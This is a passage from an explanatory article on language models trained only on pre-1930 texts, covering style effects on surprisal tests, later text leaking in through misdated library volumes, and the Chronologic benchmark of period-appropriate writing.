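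In another experiment, they had a modern model rewrite multiple-choice questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in an older style, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. None of the questions required knowledge of the future. A modern description of a 1950s event could therefore have a high surprisal partly because of its style.

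Both surprisal tests used only events that happened, so they can't show whether the models would have assigned lower probabilities to the alternatives. A fairer test of foresight would compare sentences that differ as little as possible. Suppose a model gives "Most travellers will cross the Atlantic by airship" a surprisal of 60 bits, and the same sentence with "aeroplane" 63 bits. The shared words contribute about equally to both, and the 3-bit difference means that the model gives the airship sentence $2^3 = 8$ times the probability of the other. Even this test would measure what people tended to write, which can differ from what they believed.

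### Later text in old books

A model can appear to forecast well if its training data includes text from after its cutoff date. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, correctly identified the American president of 1936. In one run it also dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. Levine and colleagues, however, describe models like Talkie as free of contamination "by construction".

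Later text also leaked into TypewriterLM's training data. When asked about Czechoslovakia, the model generated an answer stating that the country became a republic in November 1918. The researchers traced this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The series began in 1882, and the library catalogue gave that date to volumes printed much later. An earlier version of the model output a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a similar error with the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

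To see how common such leaks were, they asked the models about 1,744 of the events. By the lenient standard, at most 0.9% of any model's answers showed knowledge of an event after its cutoff. This probably understates the problem, because the models also failed to recall most of what they were supposed to know. One version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of 20.3% of the events before 1914 and 0.6% of the later ones. If it recalled leaked events as often as older ones, the share of later events in its training data would be about

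$$\frac{0.6}{20.3} \approx 3\%.$$

The true share could be higher, since a leaked event may appear in only one or two volumes.

The software that turns scanned pages into text can also split words or misread letters, and libraries add stamps and notes. A model that other researchers trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues removed many such errors and discarded badly scanned books. Any remaining errors make clean modern text look slightly less likely, whatever it describes.

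### Writing like a particular person in the past

A model used as a baseline for old predictions must also represent a particular time and kind of person. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have described the origins of Western education in India, and a wrong answer comes from an 1882 British colonial report.

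Talkie did best when the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to authentic and false answers. It chose correctly on 39.5% of fill-in-the-gap questions, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same design trained on the modern web. But Talkie did much worse than recent commercial models at writing its own answers. Its conversational version scored 22.6 out of 100 on knowledge and inference, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. On passages and dialogue written for a specified context, they scored 32.9 and 71.4 respectively, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90.

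Another language model graded these answers, but Underwood and colleagues also asked six people to rank pairs of them. When one model's writing score was 10 points higher than another's, a person had about a 55% chance of preferring its answer. The scores therefore agree with human judgement on average, but they are a poor guide to any single answer.

GPT-6 Astra is still a poor substitute for a reader of 1900, because its training text covers what happened next. The researchers also found that modern models exaggerate the past, adding "thees and thous" where they don't belong and making female characters too pious. Talkie's conversational version wrote in a style about 13 years too late on average, probably because more of its training text comes from the end of the period. Somebody who asks it what people expected in 1880 may get an answer closer to what people expected in the 1890s.

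*Chronologic* tests whether a model fits a period, and it contains no forecasts to check. It also relies on published writing, which came disproportionately from the elite. For technology, the gap between what people printed and what they knew could be large. A model trained on everything published by October 1903 would have learned from Simon Newcomb's arguments against flying machines and the New York Times editorial that put them at least a million years away, but not from the wind-tunnel measurements in the Wright brothers' notebooks.
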